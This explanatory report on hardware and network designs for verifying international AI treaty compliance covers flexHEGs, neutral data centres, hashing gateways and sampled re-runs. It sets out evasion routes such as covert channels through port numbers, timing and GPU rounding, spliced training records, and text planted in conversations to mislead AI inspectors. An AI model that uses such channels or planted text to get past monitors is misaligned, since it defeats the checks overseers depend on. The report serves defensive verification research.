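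Attestation can help even if it misses many violations. Suppose that inspections and intelligence together miss half of all violations, and that attestation would expose a fifth of the ones they miss. The share that goes undetected then falls from 50 per cent to 40. Attestation adds this benefit only if it fails for different reasons than the other methods do. If the prover's security service can both mislead the inspectors and extract keys from the chips, inspections and attestation may miss the same violations.

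Attestation can also provide evidence that guards and power meters cannot. Baker and colleagues point out that features inside a chip can show which code and data it used, while inspectors using methods outside the chip have to infer what it is doing. This could help an honest state demonstrate compliance without handing over its models. The danger is that governments might accept fewer inspections in exchange for more signed reports, even though the inspections make the reports believable.

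## Checking AI computation with fewer trusted parts

If rival states need inspectors in the data centre anyway, the verifier can use that access to depend less on the chips. Several designs do this by recording the data centre's traffic or by repeating some of its work on other machines. They differ in what the verifier still has to trust and in what the prover has to trust, since the prover would be letting a rival's equipment near its models.

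### A second processor beside the accelerator

In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would apply the rules the two sides had agreed on and could stop the server from running work that broke them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that moving the trusted part outside the accelerator makes it possible to check older GPUs and chips too complicated to inspect.

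For example, the processor could encrypt a newly trained model's weights with two keys, one from the developer and one from the verifier, before the weights left the server. The developer would send the encrypted weights to a jointly run facility for testing. The verifier would hand over its key only after the model had passed, so not even the developer could use the model before then.

This design removes the accelerator's own attestation from the TCB but adds the new processor, its code and the enclosure. The verifier has to trust the processor to enforce the rules, and the prover has to trust that a rival can't use it to steal weights or shut down servers. An open design would be easier to check than a GPU, but arms-control researchers managed to build only very simple shared chips. Baker and colleagues mention proposals that would make sabotage harder by requiring several parties' approval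 before anyone can block a server's work.

The processor also needs access to the data that the accelerators send one another. Baker and colleagues say that engineers would have to redesign NVIDIA's proprietary NVLink connections or the package that holds a GPU's memory to capture all of it. Tapping the cables between servers would be easier but would reveal less.

### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues describe two ways for a prover to show that all the computing in a declared data centre followed the rules. In both, equipment commits to the data the machines process and sends the commitments to the verifier. Later, the prover delivers the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there checks that the data match the commitments and runs the verifier's secret tests. The facility releases only the results and deletes the data.

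In the chip-based version, confidential computing on the prover's own processors and GPUs makes the commitments. The verifier still has to trust the chip makers and their keys, although inspectors would make it harder to fit an interposer. In the network-based version, equipment on the cables between groups of chips hashes the traffic. The verifier no longer depends on the accelerators' reports, but must trust the network equipment and be sure that no data can bypass it.

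The network-based version still uses confidential computing, because the neutral data centre runs the tests with it. It is safer there because each side's guards would be watching for the other's interposers. A firmware flaw or a false key from a chip maker would still be dangerous. Harack and colleagues suggest running both versions at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two separate roots of trust. But if both versions send their data to the same neutral facility, one failure there could undermine both. They also suggest using several facilities in different countries, which would reduce this risk.

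The network equipment doesn't need the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install it in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside AI chips. Neither version can by itself check work in which a model uses the internet, because the model could send or receive data that the tests can't account for. This is a large gap because AI agents often use the internet.

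Armed forces may also refuse to reveal where their AI chips are. For them, Harack and colleagues suggest a small data centre in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect before its owner hid it. They call the idea speculative and warn that a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, then work out the container's position from the time its sensors registered the event.

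### Encryption and network taps

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to be enough on its own to verify compliance: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The essential feature of the chip layer is secure boot, which would keep in place the firmware that certifies every job. Confidential computing is optional in that layer and only adds a private way to run the verifier's tests on the prover's models.

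Confidential computing can interfere with the network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. For example, a tap between Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode would record only ciphertext. Baker and colleagues suggest two solutions. The prover could give the encryption keys to checking machines that it supervises, if the hardware allows this. Or it could leave confidential computing off in normal operation and turn it on only for occasional tests on a few machines, but it would then lose most of the protection against thieves.

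Disclosing keys is the better solution where the hardware permits it. Harack and colleagues recommend a separate key for each job, because disclosing a chip's permanent key would destroy the security the prover relies on.

Network taps are harder to reconcile with users' privacy. To check traffic from WhatsApp's Private Processing later, someone would have to keep the messages or their decryption keys, which would undermine Meta's privacy promise.

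### A gateway that hashes all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) describes a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. It also removes places where the prover could hide a message, which are common in ordinary internet traffic. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a port number, and it could choose 5000 to signal a 0 and 5001 to signal a 1.

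The gateway replaces such choices with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

The prover and verifier don't have to trust any of the same processors in the gateway. An optical splitter copies the hashes on their way to the verifier, and the prover compares the copy with hashes it calculates itself to confirm that the verifier's equipment sends out nothing else. The prover also has to keep the verifier from guessing what was hashed. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look for the match. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

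The paper reports no hardware prototype. The team ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, and Cankaya cites a project in which the German stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and record trading traffic. No one has yet tested these parts together in a gateway that can resist attack by a state.

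The prover also has to store the original traffic. The paper's deliberately high estimate for 100,000 GPUs is 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with that many GPUs.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Re-running a model on a GPU can give slightly different numbers, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could hide data in them. The paper puts this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

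200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is the worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the prover controlling every answer.

### Cankaya's design, step by step

The gateway collects evidence, and another system checks it. Cankaya's 2026 reference design, a working draft, covers both steps. Suppose a user sends a question to a model running on a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators with a tap on its link to the outside.

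1. An optical splitter copies the traffic to the tap. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light passes into both.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting it. Its circuits are fixed and it runs no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.
3. The hashes pass through a device that the prover controls. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, which removes any message hidden in the original light or its timing. Splitters let the prover check the hashes and let the verifier confirm that the prover forwarded them unchanged.
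4. The prover keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular question.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the prover's data centre.
6. The prover gives the original data to at least three sets of machines in that room. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, and the prover fails if they don't.
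7. Each set re-runs the work. A fast but untrusted GPU receives only the inputs, so it can't simply copy the answer that the prover claims. A much simpler trusted machine compares the GPU's result with the claim.
8. Each set then applies the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.
9. The sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves the room, and it may contain only the hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

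Both sides have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. These contain no computing parts, so inspectors from each side can examine them and take samples to a laboratory.

Each side also has to trust the machine it uses for comparison, which can be small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research project whose similar output checker took 3,543 lines of hardware code. That is about a tenth of the number of lines that version 1.5 added to Intel's TDX module.

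The design suits inference better than training. A chatbot's questions and answers cross the pod's outside link, but a large training run spreads over many pods. To monitor such a run, the verifier would need either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster connections inside it. This is a serious limitation for a treaty about training.

### Why a few thousand samples can be enough

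Cankaya assumes what the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. A state that wants to appear to keep a treaty has to evade the checks every time, while an attacker that doesn't mind being detected can keep trying after it fails.

If a fraction *f* of the recorded workloads break the rules and the verifier re-runs *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is the same as for finding doctored GPUs:

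1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this gives

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| Workloads re-run | Chance of a catch if 1 in 100 breaks the rules | If 1 in 1,000 does | If 1 in a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

The size of the data centre makes almost no difference, and neither does spreading the work over time. A verifier that re-runs 100 workloads a day completes 3,000 in a month.

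The last column shows how much detection depends on the kind of violation. In one of Cankaya's examples, a company with 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1 per cent of them are forbidden, that is 17 million requests, and a sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one. But a small team planning a cyberattack might need only 17,000 answers, or one request in a million. Sampling is therefore much better at catching mass misuse than at catching a few dangerous conversations.

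The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the checks never miss a violation. If they miss half, 3,000 samples give only a 78 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and the verifier needs about 6,000 to get back to 95 per cent. Comparing a model with an approved list is easy, but deciding whether a conversation helps someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, though a prover could plant text in the conversation to mislead them.

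The verifier must also choose its samples unpredictably, after the prover has committed to the records. The records must be complete, because sampling cannot select unrecorded work. The design therefore still needs workload accounting and a way to find hidden data centres.

Training records allow subtler tricks. Baker and colleagues describe a prover that joins the records of two separate runs and presents them as one. The only false step is at the join, which a random sample would probably miss, so the verifier also needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every step. A prover could also write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. A re-run would reproduce the result, and only someone who examined the code or data would discover the trick.

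### Reproducing a calculation exactly

GPUs round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A checker that rejects every difference may therefore reject an honest prover's work, but tolerating small differences could let a dishonest prover hide messages in them.

Cankaya argues that exact re-runs are possible if the prover records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among the chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes while the model is serving users. Cankaya has built a proof-of-concept program, not designed for speed, that reproduces the arithmetic on different hardware, and has tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites further evidence that exact re-runs are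 practical. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software for a frontier model that gives identical results however many requests it processes together.

One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing as running the real one, which would make it practical only at very small scales. Checking only a sample of requests keeps the scale small. Emulating 3,000 requests would take as much computing as running 30 million ordinary ones, or less than 0.2 per cent of the daily total in Cankaya's example. Repeating the emulation on three sets of machines would raise this to about 0.5 per cent. This overhead looks manageable for inference, but emulating a single step of a large training run would take far more computing than emulating a chat request.

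Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, because the verifier's machines would never handle the prover's data. Cankaya cites a time of 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs. But nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly inside such a proof with a reasonable amount of computation.

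### Guards, leaks and false alarms

Replacing trusted chips with cables and taps makes the building's physical security more important. Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters, and any equipment they touch. Inspectors must also check random samples of the hardware. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but these figures are targets, not estimates.

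A prover could also try to send data past the taps through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya recommends jamming the radio signals and filtering the power lines, and considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a kilobit a second than to stop them altogether. At one kilobit a second, extracting a secretly trained one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending out a 1,000-character answer from it would take eight seconds.

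The sealed room needs stricter protection because it holds the verifier's machines alongside the prover's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. It may contain only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. The verifier's machine could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking a result, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

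Hardware and software errors can also make honest workloads fail their checks. If one honest workload in 10,000 failed this way, a verifier that re-ran 3,000 a day would see about 110 false alarms a year. Treating each one as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse, but if the verifier dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off a real violation as another error. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn in advance which errors are common and to agree on a procedure that establishes the cause. Neither this design nor the gateway has had a full-scale trial, so nobody knows how often such errors would happen.

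The table compares each design with ordinary attestation by the prover's own chips.

| Design | What it removes from the TCB | What it adds to the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs | The accelerator's own attestation | A secure processor that both sides trust, its code and keys, and a tamper-proof enclosure |
| Harack and colleagues, chip-based | The prover's staff as the only guards against physical attack | Inspectors and a jointly guarded neutral data centre |
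| Harack and colleagues, network-based | Attestation by the chips in the prover's data centre | Network equipment, inspectors, and a neutral data centre that still uses confidential computing |
| Baker and colleagues, six layers | Dependence on any one layer, if the layers fail for different reasons | Taps, sensors, checking machines, and people willing to report violations |
| Gateway | Any processor at the data centre's edge that both sides must trust | Each side's own hashing and random-number devices, splitters, guards, and a separate system for checking the data |
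| Cankaya | Any processor that both sides must trust | Each side's own taps and comparing machines, splitters, one-way links, guards, and software for exact re-runs |
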